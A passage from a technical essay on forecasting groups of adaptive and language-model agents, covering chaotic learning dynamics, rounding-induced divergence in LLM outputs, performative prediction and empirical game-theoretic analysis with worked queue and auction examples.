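These limits come from a calculation that assumes a very large number of actions. Sanders and colleagues checked it against simulations of only two to five agents, because a game with ten agents and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs. They used 500 random starting points for each setting. The unstable region grew as the theory predicted, but with five agents and four actions each it was somewhat smaller than calculated.

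Adapting agents can also fail to settle in games with few actions. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies large groups in which every agent has only two actions and plays a separate small game with each of the others. Depending on memory loss and how competitive the game is, the group has one resting point, has many, or never settles.

All of these models with many agents let every agent affect every other. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2023) instead placed agents on a network, where each plays only against its neighbours. They found that stability depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. A thousand purchasing agents that each negotiate with four suppliers may therefore be no less stable than a hundred that do the same. But if they all respond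 to one shared price or queue, every agent is in effect a neighbour of every other, so the total number would matter.

### What chaos rules out and what it leaves

*Chaos in reason* (2026) defines a system as chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. A difference of δ becomes about δ × exp(λt) after t rounds, where λ is a positive number called the *Lyapunov exponent*. Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity in a simplified model of the atmosphere in 1963. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that it limits how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, however accurate their starting data.

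Better measurement therefore extends the forecast only a little. If errors double each round, an initial error of 0.1% grows to 10% in about seven rounds. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate adds ten rounds.

Short-term forecasts remain possible, and in simple cases they don't require knowing the learning rule. The forecaster can look for past moments that resemble the present and see what followed. Galla and Farmer note that this fails when the chaos involves many independent quantities, because close matches are too rare in any reasonable amount of data. They conjecture that in some games no learning method could do better. In their chaotic games, large changes in payoffs came in bursts separated by calmer periods. An observer might therefore be able to forecast that the next few rounds will be volatile without knowing who will gain.

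Long-run averages can settle even when agents' behavior is chaotic. In the queue example, agents with full memory prefer A or B according to the total difference between the two waits so far. This total can't keep growing, because a strong preference for A soon makes A crowded. The average wait at A therefore approaches 6 minutes, so the average number of agents there approaches 60.

Agents can face long waits even when the average is steady, as the alternating agents in the first section did. In the first 15 rounds, agents in the two chaotic runs wait about 8 minutes on average. The average number at A also depends on memory. With no memory and β = 1, it is about 51.

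An observer can also calculate a range without knowing where the agents start. With no memory and β = 0.2, between 31 and 77 agents are at A in every round after the first. With β = 1, the range is 2 to almost 100, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. To give a narrower forecast, an observer needs the distribution of outcomes. An observer who knows the game and the learning rule can estimate it by simulating many starting points.

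### Too many equilibria, or none within reach

A group that settles can still be hard to forecast if it could settle on more than one outcome. In the game between Ann and Bob from the first section, each gets 1 if the result is up-left or down-right. Suppose both learn by the rule above with no memory and β = 4. If each starts with a 51% chance of playing its part in up-left, they end up playing those actions about 98% of the time. If each starts at 49%, they end up at down-right instead. The payoffs don't favor either outcome, so a forecaster has to know the starting point to within a percentage point or two.

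A forecaster who knows the agents' shared conventions can use them to predict which option the agents will choose. For example, two agents built on the same model may both favour the first option in a list. The forecaster has to learn these conventions by studying the agents, because they can't be worked out from the game alone.

Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that, for games in general, it is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, which a computer can find by following a path from a known starting point to its end, but the path may be exponentially long. Chan and Galla note that methods for finding equilibria typically need computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. If the time doubled with each extra action, 50 more actions would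 multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

If a learning rule were easy to simulate and quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating agents that follow it. So if there is no fast method for finding equilibria in every game, no such learning rule can exist.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and in many practical games an equilibrium is easy to find. For the two queues, finding it took two comparisons. A forecaster should be most doubtful about an equilibrium when the game is large and has no such simple structure.

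### Rounding errors in language models

Knowing everything about a group of language-model agents might not be enough to predict what they do, because two runs from the same starting point might differ. One reason is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

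Companies that run language models process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change how the results are rounded. *LLM-42* (2026) traces differences in the outputs of identical requests to this effect. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, giving each possible next token a score. At the temperature 0 setting, it always takes the token with the highest score, which in theory makes its output repeatable. But if the top two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change which is higher. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

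Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, directly tested the role of near-ties between candidate tokens. They had five agents, all using the same small open model, discuss a health-financing decision for 20 rounds, and made sure that undisturbed runs repeated exactly. They then slightly altered the model's internal numbers as it generated a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials when the top two tokens had close scores, and in none of 2,560 trials when one token had a clear lead.

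The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts through the rest of the discussion, and three led to a different final decision. These 15 were not a representative sample, and many of the disturbances were probably much larger than ordinary rounding errors. The experiment therefore shows how a small error could change a group's decision, but it does not measure how often that happens.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny disturbances inside a model, such as rounding errors, either disappeared completely or grew rapidly within its early layers. The paper also attributes failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several agents to rounding, but this remains a guess because the researchers didn't test any such system.

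In ordinary use, repeated runs at temperature 0 differ noticeably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the same 500 software problems ten times under each of twelve set-ups. One agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems across runs. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the same model tried 980 web-development tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them changed between pass and fail. Neither result isolates the effect of rounding, since the agents' tools and test environments can also vary.

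Operators can remove this source of variation. *CoRun* (2026) lists several serving systems that make a model's calculations independent of the batch. This lets a developer replay a run exactly, which helps when investigating an accident. It helps less with forecasting, because the developer doesn't control the servers behind other people's agents and can't reproduce those agents' inputs exactly. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, found that even groups whose runs repeat exactly can reach different decisions after a harmless rewording of the task.

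The effect of rounding errors on a forecast depends on the group. At the queues with β = 0.2, each round halves any small error, so it soon becomes negligible. In a chaotic group, or one close to the dividing line between two equilibria, the same error can change the rest of the run. Many agents also choose their tokens partly at random, so their runs differ even without rounding errors.

### How well the models fit language-model agents

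Galla and Farmer argue that any real game could have come from their random process, so its value of Γ gives a good estimate of how learning in it will behave. This is reasonable when one knows nothing else about the game, but markets, queues and auctions have a structure that random payoffs almost never produce. At the queues, an agent's payoff depends only on how many others choose A, which makes the equilibrium and the long-run average easy to find. A forecaster who knows such facts should use them instead of the averages for random games.

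The fixed learning rule is a bigger simplification. A language model's parameters usually stay the same while it is in use, and it adapts through the text it receives, such as notes, recent results or messages. The length of its record could serve as a rough counterpart of α, and how sharply it responds to differences in payoffs as a counterpart of β. A developer could estimate both by showing the agent made-up histories and recording its choices, but the estimates might change with the wording of the prompt.

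Economists have made such estimates for people. Galla and Farmer cite pooled experiments in which α/β was about 0.03, low enough to put people in or near the chaotic region if they learned the same way in large games. They warn that the estimates varied considerably and came from games with few actions. The ratio also depends on the payoff units, since β multiplies the payoffs, so a figure from one setting does not apply directly to another.

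The theory is most useful for helping developers decide what to measure. Groups are more likely to be unstable if their members respond sharply, affect many others and reconsider at the same time. Agents that run on the same model and check a shared price on the hour could easily meet all three conditions. The effect of memory is harder to predict, because in the queue example a longer memory both delays instability and makes chaos possible.

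Language-model agents can also notice a pattern and act on it, which the learning rule cannot do. When the queues swing between 2 and nearly 100 agents, an agent that sees the pattern can predict which queue will be crowded next and choose the other. This works only while few agents do it, as with the forecasting rules in Arthur's bar puzzle.

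## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

Suppose an app shows all one hundred agents at the two queues the same forecast of how many of them will choose queue A. The agents believe the forecast and have no other information. The wait is 6 minutes at queue B and 0.1 minutes per agent at A. If the app forecasts 40, every agent expects to wait 4 minutes at A, so all of them choose A and the true number is 100. The same happens with any forecast below 60. If the app forecasts 60 or more, no agent expects to save time at A, so all of them choose B. Every forecast the app can publish is therefore wrong, and the least inaccurate is 59, which is off by 41.

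More data about the agents would not help, because even with complete data the app could still have no correct number to publish. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it was about. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the theory and statistics of the day.

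### When an accurate public forecast exists

Agents from different developers will rarely all switch queues at exactly 6 minutes. Suppose some prefer queue A for other reasons, such as a lower price, and others dislike it, so that the longest wait an agent accepts at A varies evenly from 2 to 10 minutes across the group. If the app forecasts F agents at A, each agent expects to wait 0.1F minutes there and chooses A if its limit is higher. For forecasts between 20 and 100, the number at A is then

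R(F) = 100 × (10 − 0.1F) / 8 = 125 − 1.25F.

The forecast comes true if R(F) = F, which gives F = 125/2.25, or about 56.

| Published forecast | Agents at A if all are identical | Agents at A if their limits differ | Average wait if their limits differ (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 75 | 7.1 |
| 56 | 100 | 55 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 76 | 0 | 30 | 5.1 |

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still accurate after the agents have reacted to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The number at A is always between 0 and 100, so R(F) is at least F when F is 0 and at most F when F is 100. If R is continuous, R(F) must therefore equal F for some forecast from 0 to 100.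 With identical agents, R drops from 100 to 0 at a forecast of 60, so no forecast is self-consistent.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that John Muth built his influential 1961 work on these proofs. His theory of rational expectations assumes that people's forecasts agree, on average, with the model that describes those people. The paper also reports an objection that the result seldom applies because real reactions are rarely continuous.

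This objection matters for AI agents because a thousand copies of one model with the same cut-off move R in a single large step. R always moves in steps, since agents come in whole numbers, but a step of one agent reduces the forecast's accuracy very little. The 1954 result is therefore most useful for varied groups of agents.

Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. In the game between Ann and Bob, a trusted forecaster can bring about either up-left or down-right by announcing it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a public probability, can influence politics in this way. Their prices are most likely to be self-fulfilling when no poll or expert consensus competes with them. They are most likely to be self-defeating when a win looks so certain that supporters stay at home, or when the price motivates the losing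 side. Nobody has yet measured these effects well, because the news that moves a price also influences voters.

### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

A forecaster usually doesn't know R and has to learn from results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Their main device is a map D from each predictive model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. For the app, θ is the published number F, and D(F) puts all the probability on R(F).

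They define two kinds of solution:

- A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the deployed model causes.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that it would cause itself.

Many developers respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that arrived under the previous one. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. For the app, retraining on the latest result means publishing the last observed number at A as its next forecast. Its forecasts run 50, 63, 47, 66, 42, 73, 34, 82, 22, 97, 4, 100, 0, and then alternate between 100 and 0. Retraining moves them further from 56, the self-consistent forecast.

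Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s × m / c < 1.

Here s is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. m limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and c is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For squared error m and c are equal, so the condition is s < 1. The app's sensitivity is 1.25, the slope of R. If the agents' limits ranged from 0 to 12 minutes instead, the sensitivity would be 10/12, or about 0.83, and each round of retraining would shrink the error by at least 17%. More varied agents are easier to forecast because fewer of them change their minds at once.

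Past this threshold, retraining can fail, and stable models can be hard to find by any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model just past the threshold is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general. That result concerns models with many parameters. The app has only one, so it could publish a forecast, check whether more or fewer agents turned up than predicted, and keep halving the range of possible forecasts.

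The forecaster could also update more slowly. If it moves only halfway from its last forecast to the latest result, its successive forecasts are 50, 56.3, 55.5 and 55.6. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a general version of this method, which adds a term to the training objective to prevent large jumps between models. Changing the speed of updates cannot produce a stable forecast for identical agents, because none exists.

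### Accurate forecasts can be poor ones

An optimal model can give inaccurate probabilities when its forecasts affect the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance of heads, which becomes 77%, but it has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

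Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. If the agents' limits differ, the app could steer them too by forecasting that 76 agents will go to A. Only 30 would go, so the forecast would be wrong by 46, but the average wait would be as short as possible. This would work until the agents compared the forecasts with the queues.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence. Otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to a stable model that has the highest loss of any model.

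Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster that may randomise can always be accurate in a weaker sense, however abruptly people react. Suppose the agents are identical and the app publishes 59 with probability 60/101 and 60 otherwise. The number at A is then 100 or 0 and averages 59.4, which is also the average forecast. These forecasts pass a statistical test that treats 59 and 60 as nearly the same number. Yet every forecast is wrong by 41 or 60, and the agents wait 8.4 minutes on average. Perdomo gives a similar example in which a forecast passes all such tests with the largest squared error that any forecast could have.

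The app would do better to draw a separate number for each agent. About 59 agents would then choose A in each run, give or take five, but the app would no longer publish a single forecast.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to many common training methods. A method's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If average regret goes to zero, a forecaster that picks at random from all the models deployed so far is close to stable, however the agents react. This guarantee rules out a cycle in which the forecaster always has a reason to retrain, but it allows large errors. For example, if the app publishes the average of all past results to identical agents, its forecasts approach 60, but the number of agents at A keeps jumping between 0 and 100, so the typical error is about 49.

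### Several forecasters at once

When drivers use several navigation apps, each app's forecast of travel times depends on where all the apps send people. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to such cases in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. At a stable equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing its forecast if the data that all the forecasts together cause stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, no forecaster can do better when it also accounts for how its own forecast affects the data. If forecasters that simply retrain reach an equilibrium, it is a stable one.

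Narang and colleagues proved that they do if

√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1,

where rᵢ is the ratio s × m / c for forecaster i. If each has a ratio of 0.5, three forecasters meet the condition and four do not. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee needs no such condition and holds for any number of forecasters, but it again applies to a random mixture of past models. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) studies how the outcome can range from global stability to chaos.

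Dividing the hundred agents at the queues among more apps makes no difference if all the apps retrain together. Suppose each app serves an equal share of the agents and forecasts the total at A. The left-hand side of the condition is 1.25 with one app or ten, and the forecasts swing as before. If two apps take turns retraining, their forecasts converge to 56. An operator who can't make the agents more varied may therefore be able to stabilise a group by staggering the updates. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes another version of the model, in which forecasters influence only those they are connected to.

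### The Lucas critique and self-undermining strategies

A developer who trains an agent on records of past behaviour faces a similar problem, even without publishing a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships measured under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, and Perdomo considers the question of public forecasts central to it. Releasing a new AI agent corresponds to changing the policy.

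Suppose records show that an internet provider grants half of all requests for a discount, whatever the amount. An agent that asks for x dollars then expects to save 0.5x, so training on the records teaches it to ask for more. Suppose that once the agent is in use, the provider responds by reducing the share of requests it grants from 50% by one percentage point for each dollar requested. The expected saving becomes x × (0.5 − 0.01x), which peaks at 25 dollars and falls to zero at 50. Between 25 and 50 dollars, asking for more improves the agent's score on the records but reduces its expected saving in use.

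Trivedi and colleagues call this the *self-undermining property*. If J_train is performance on past data and J_deploy is performance after others have adapted, the property holds when

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

so the direction that improves the first most quickly makes the second worse. They show that it arises if the others respond smoothly with best responses, their responses harm the agent, and the harm outweighs the direct gain. These conditions fit haggling well but do not fit every situation. At the queues, agents that respond to a crowd at A by moving to B shorten the wait for those who stay.

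Economists usually answer Lucas by modelling things that stay the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences. In the queue example, the agents' limits stay the same, so a forecaster who knows them can calculate the response to any forecast, even one that nobody has published before. Likewise, a developer who knew the provider's new rule could work out the 25-dollar request before release. But it is hard to know what will stay the same, since the provider might replace its rule with an agent of its own.

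### Whether prediction can replace participation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even an extremely capable AI system could not get good results among other adapting agents by prediction alone. It would have to take part in the process by which a group settles on one equilibrium instead of another, which they call cooperation.

They first argue that deploying capable agents at scale creates situations that have never existed, so past data cannot show how others will respond. This is a sound objection to relying on past data, but a forecaster can also reason from a model of the agents. The calculation for identical agents would predict a crowd at A even if no app had ever published a forecast. A developer can also learn from a small release. Showing various forecasts to ten randomly chosen agents would give a rough idea of their limits, and so of how a hundred would react. The objection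 is stronger when agents may invent new strategies that the model leaves out. For example, a model in which restaurants can only accept or refuse bookings would not have predicted overbooking.

Their next premise is reflexivity, which means that agents react to being predicted. They point to financial markets, where traders exploit predictable patterns until the patterns disappear, and to epidemics, where people change their behaviour in response to forecasts. But the 1954 results show that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Such reactions mainly rule out forecasts that one agent could use against another. In matching pennies, for example, the only forecast of the next move that stays accurate once published is even odds, and Foster and Young's theorem shows how hard it is for agents to learn those odds. By contrast, the prediction that a trading rule will stop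 working once many traders use it can remain true when everyone knows it.

*Price as Focal Point* suggests using prediction markets to tie an AI system's training to real events instead of a score that the system could game. But if market prices influence those events, as the paper also argues, the events are no longer an independent check.

The last premise is that joint behaviour has too many possibilities to model. Forecasters often simplify by treating the other agents as fixed, which brings back the original error. If they instead model what the others think about them, they face an endless regress of agents simulating one another. Some situations avoid both problems. In the queue example, only the number of agents at A matters. Reasoning about reactions to reactions, starting from 50, gives the same widening swings as retraining, but solving R(F) = F gives 56 directly. This shortcut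 requires knowing R, and it is less likely to work in settings such as a supply chain, where each agent's result depends on what particular partners do.

Coarse and conditional forecasts can therefore stay true even if all three premises hold. Trivedi and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe adaptations as "predictable in kind" though uncertain in detail. The conditional forecast "If identical agents all see the same forecast, they will all choose the same queue" stays true after publication. It is also useful, because it gives the operator a reason to vary what the agents see.

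Their conclusion is most convincing when several outcomes are self-consistent, as in Ann and Bob's game. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the players must then decide which outcome to announce, and announcing one helps to bring it about. But this problem arises because there are several equilibria, and it would arise in a small, familiar game too. The queues with differing limits have only one self-consistent forecast, which even determines which agents go to A, so the forecaster has no choice of outcome to make.

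Trivedi and colleagues also respond to the argument that larger models will learn to predict these reactions. They say that decades of better modelling have not made markets predictable over long periods, and that language models still do badly in some repeated games. They argue that if scale were enough, such failures should become rarer as models improve. The study they cite on repeated games dates from 2025, so it can't show whether newer models fail less often.

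They also argue that people in an open society must be able to challenge decisions that affect them, so even a system that foresaw every reaction would have no right to impose the outcome it had calculated.

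## Estimating the game from simulated play

A formula gives every agent's wait at the two queues. Nobody has such a formula for a marketplace in which agents search, haggle and pay, but a developer may be able to simulate the marketplace and run agents in it. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* estimates payoffs from such runs and then applies game theory to the estimates. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald survey two decades of this work, much of it on auctions and financial markets, in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024).

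The analyst works in a loop:

1. Pick a few candidate strategies.
2. Simulate combinations of them, many times each.
3. Average the payoffs. The resulting table is the *empirical game*.
4. Find an equilibrium of the table.
5. Search for a new strategy that would earn more against that equilibrium. If one turns up, add it and go back to step 2.

### Three bidders with three strategies

In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three agents bid for three goods sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Each agent calculates how much the good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The three strategies are the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agents are interchangeable, so only the number of agents using each fraction matters, which leaves 10 combinations to simulate instead of 27. The table shows one agent's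 average payoff over 10,000 runs of each combination.

| The two rivals' fractions | Agent bids 0.3 | Agent bids 0.5 | Agent bids 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

In the only equilibrium, all three bid 0.3. Each earns 51.5, and a bidder who switched alone to 0.5 or 0.7 would earn 44.2 or 28.9. But if all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switched alone to 0.3 would earn 36.9. A slightly larger error in either average would have produced a second equilibrium in the table. Equilibria that appear only because of sampling error are *spurious*. In 100 random versions of a similar auction, Wellman and colleagues found many spurious equilibria after 100 runs per combination,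 and steadily fewer after 200, 500 and 1,000.

The table also covers only three fractions. A fraction of 0.4 earns about 50.5 against two rivals at 0.3, so adding it would leave the equilibrium in place. Adding 0.2 might eliminate it, and an analyst has good reason to try 0.2 because the lowest of the three fractions did best.

### What the simulations cost

With n interchangeable agents and k strategies, the number of combinations is

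(n + k − 1)! / (n! × (k − 1)!).

Five agents with four strategies make 56 combinations, and one hundred agents make 176,851.

*Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from the true mean, gives the number of runs that each combination needs. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the table contains G of them. To put all of them within ε of their true values at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run each combination

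m = ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²)

times. With five agents, each strategy appears in 35 of the 56 combinations, so G is 4 × 35 = 140. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, m is ln(5,600)/0.005, or about 1,730.

| Agents | Combinations | Payoffs | Runs per combination | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 140 | about 1,730 | about 97,000 |
| 100 | 176,851 | 686,800 | about 3,430 | about 606 million |

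Because G is inside a logarithm, going from five agents to a hundred only doubles the number of runs per combination. The larger group needs far more runs in total because it has so many more combinations. Halving ε for a more precise estimate quadruples the number of runs. In a supply-chain game that Wellman and colleagues describe, a single run took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, one processor would need about 77 years to fill the five-agent table.

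Analysts can often use far fewer runs. Hoeffding's formula allows for payoffs that vary as much as their range permits. If the payoffs' standard deviation is at most 0.1, a related formula that uses the variance requires about 185 runs per combination instead of 1,730. In the supply-chain game, much of the variation came from swings in consumer demand, and correcting each payoff for the demand in that run reduced the simulation needed by up to half. Checking a proposed equilibrium also takes much less simulation than filling the whole table. To test whether a hundred agents that all use one of the four strategies are in equilibrium, an analyst needs to simulate only that combination and the three in which a single agent switches.

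For large groups, analysts can treat blocks of agents as single players. In one version, they let one agent choose freely and divide the other 99 into three blocks of 33, each of which uses a single strategy. With four strategies, this reduces the number of combinations from 176,851 to 80. In the two-queue example, which has two strategies, the number falls from 101 to 8. An agent at A then waits 0.1, 3.4, 6.7 or 10 minutes, depending on how many blocks also choose A. Because each extra agent adds the same amount to the wait, this method gives the exact equilibrium in which every agent randomises, with a probability of 59/99 for A. In games without this property, the error can be arbitrarily large. Wellman and colleagues report that the error was small in simulated financial markets with up to 216 agents.

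### What the guarantee covers

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves two results for the case where every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value. Every equilibrium of the simulated game is then an approximate equilibrium of the table, in which no agent could gain more than 2ε by switching alone. Conversely, in every such approximate equilibrium of the table, no agent could gain more than 4ε by switching alone in the simulated game. The bound rises by 2ε each time because a gain is the difference between two payoffs, each of which may be wrong by ε.

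These margins can be wide. Suppose random delays affect the waits at the two queues, so a developer has to estimate the average waits by simulation. If a 10-minute wait counts as 1, an error of 0.05 is half a minute. Even if the estimates happened to be perfect, the developer could rule out only the splits in which some agent would save more than a minute by switching, which leaves every split with 49 to 70 agents at A. With unlucky errors, splits with as few as 39 or as many as 80 agents at A could remain.

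Actual errors are often much smaller than the guaranteed limit. Wellman and colleagues ran each combination of strategies in a two-bidder auction only 20 times, which guaranteed the payoffs only to within about 5.6. In the equilibrium they found, an agent could gain just 0.01 by switching strategies. They also estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing at random from the recorded payoffs, rebuilding the payoff table each time and measuring how much the result changes. This put the possible gain below 0.72 with 95% confidence. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. For example, if a simulated market crashes once in a thousand runs and none of the recorded runs includes a crash, redrawing from them will never produce one.

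The guarantee applies only to the given simulator and list of strategies. It does not cover strategies that the analyst left out, and running more simulations does not fix this.

### Searching for missing strategies

Wellman and colleagues use a game between two agents, each with four strategies, to show how much an omission can matter. The table gives an agent's payoff.

| Agent's strategy | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
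|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose an analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With strategy 1 alone, both agents play it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. After the analyst adds strategy 2, both play that, and the possible gain rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The forecast is an exact equilibrium of the table at every stage, but it gets worse with each addition until the analyst adds strategy 4, which corrects it.

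An analyst who looks for the best response at each step avoids this. The best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4. In a table with just these two, both agents play 4, and no other strategy in the full game does better against it, so the search ends after one addition. This procedure is called the *double oracle* method. In 2017, DeepMind researchers generalised it as *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which trains each new strategy by trial and error against a chosen mixture of the earlier ones.

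The mixture of earlier strategies that a program trains against affects which new strategies it finds. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against the latest strategy learns paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again, and it keeps cycling. If it trains against the equilibrium of everything found so far, it stops once it has all three. But the equilibrium may leave out strategies that real opponents would use, so it is not always the best target. One remedy is to give every earlier strategy some minimum share of the training. Wellman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which target works best for a given game.

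In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman kept the order of moves in the empirical game and trained new strategies against equilibria that also require sensible choices in situations that normal play would never reach. This gave better empirical games than training against ordinary Nash equilibria. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the new strategies as readable code.

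A better strategy may exist even when a search finds none, because the training may have missed it. Training also can't discover an action that the simulator leaves out, such as overbooking by restaurants.

### Strategies written by language models

Simulating language-model agents directly is slow because each decision takes a call to a model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had models write strategies in advance. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words, to serve either its own user's interest or the group's, and then turned the description into code. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, aim and game, 9,216 in all. A program takes almost no compute to run, and a developer can read it before releasing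 it.

One of the three games was a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, an agent either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double in value and everyone shares them equally. Each agent gets 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2/64, or about 0.03, of the unit it contributes.

Groups of one model's programs earned less as the share of selfish programs rose. In the public goods game, the total payoff collapsed for Claude and GPT once the share of programs with the collective attitude fell to about 40%. But Gemini's groups still did well when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs cooperated more.

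Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, every user's agent played four games. Each user then compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and might copy that user's model and attitude. After 2,000 generations, the total payoffs were as follows, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
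|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (all benefit if at least half contribute) | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource (agents harvest a stock that regrows) | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. Each figure comes from 100 simulations with roughly 8 billion decisions in total, far too many to query a model for each one.

The six pairs of model and attitude serve as the strategies of an empirical game. The researchers simulated imitation instead of solving for an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on how users copy one another. Under their rule, a user who sees no difference in payoff still copies half the time, and the largest possible difference moves the probability only to 27% or 73%. Changing how strongly users respond to payoff differences changed the results, although larger groups remained riskier. Willis and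 colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", since it shows where imitation leads but not how quickly a real population would get there. The programs are also an imperfect stand-in for live agents, because a model can rethink its plan when it sees a shared resource collapse, but a program can change course only if its code provides for that.

### Choosing a model as a strategy

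A company that sends an agent into a negotiation must choose which model will run it. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) treats this choice as a game of its own, in which the strategies are models. The study matched ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against one another in five simple games.

No model was best in every game, and size predicted payoff poorly, with a correlation of only 0.37. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest average payoff in three of the five games. One of these was chicken, in which each agent wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. The Granite model with 8 billion parameters refused to give way in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion always gave way. A forecaster who knows only which company made a counterparty's model may therefore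 get its behaviour completely wrong.

The payoffs were noisy. The researchers could detect more differences between models as they added runs, up to about 150 per pairing, and they used 300. By Hoeffding's inequality, 300 runs would guarantee all 100 payoffs in a ten-model table only to within about 0.12. In the game of chicken, the two best models averaged 0.875 and 0.873, too close to say which was better.

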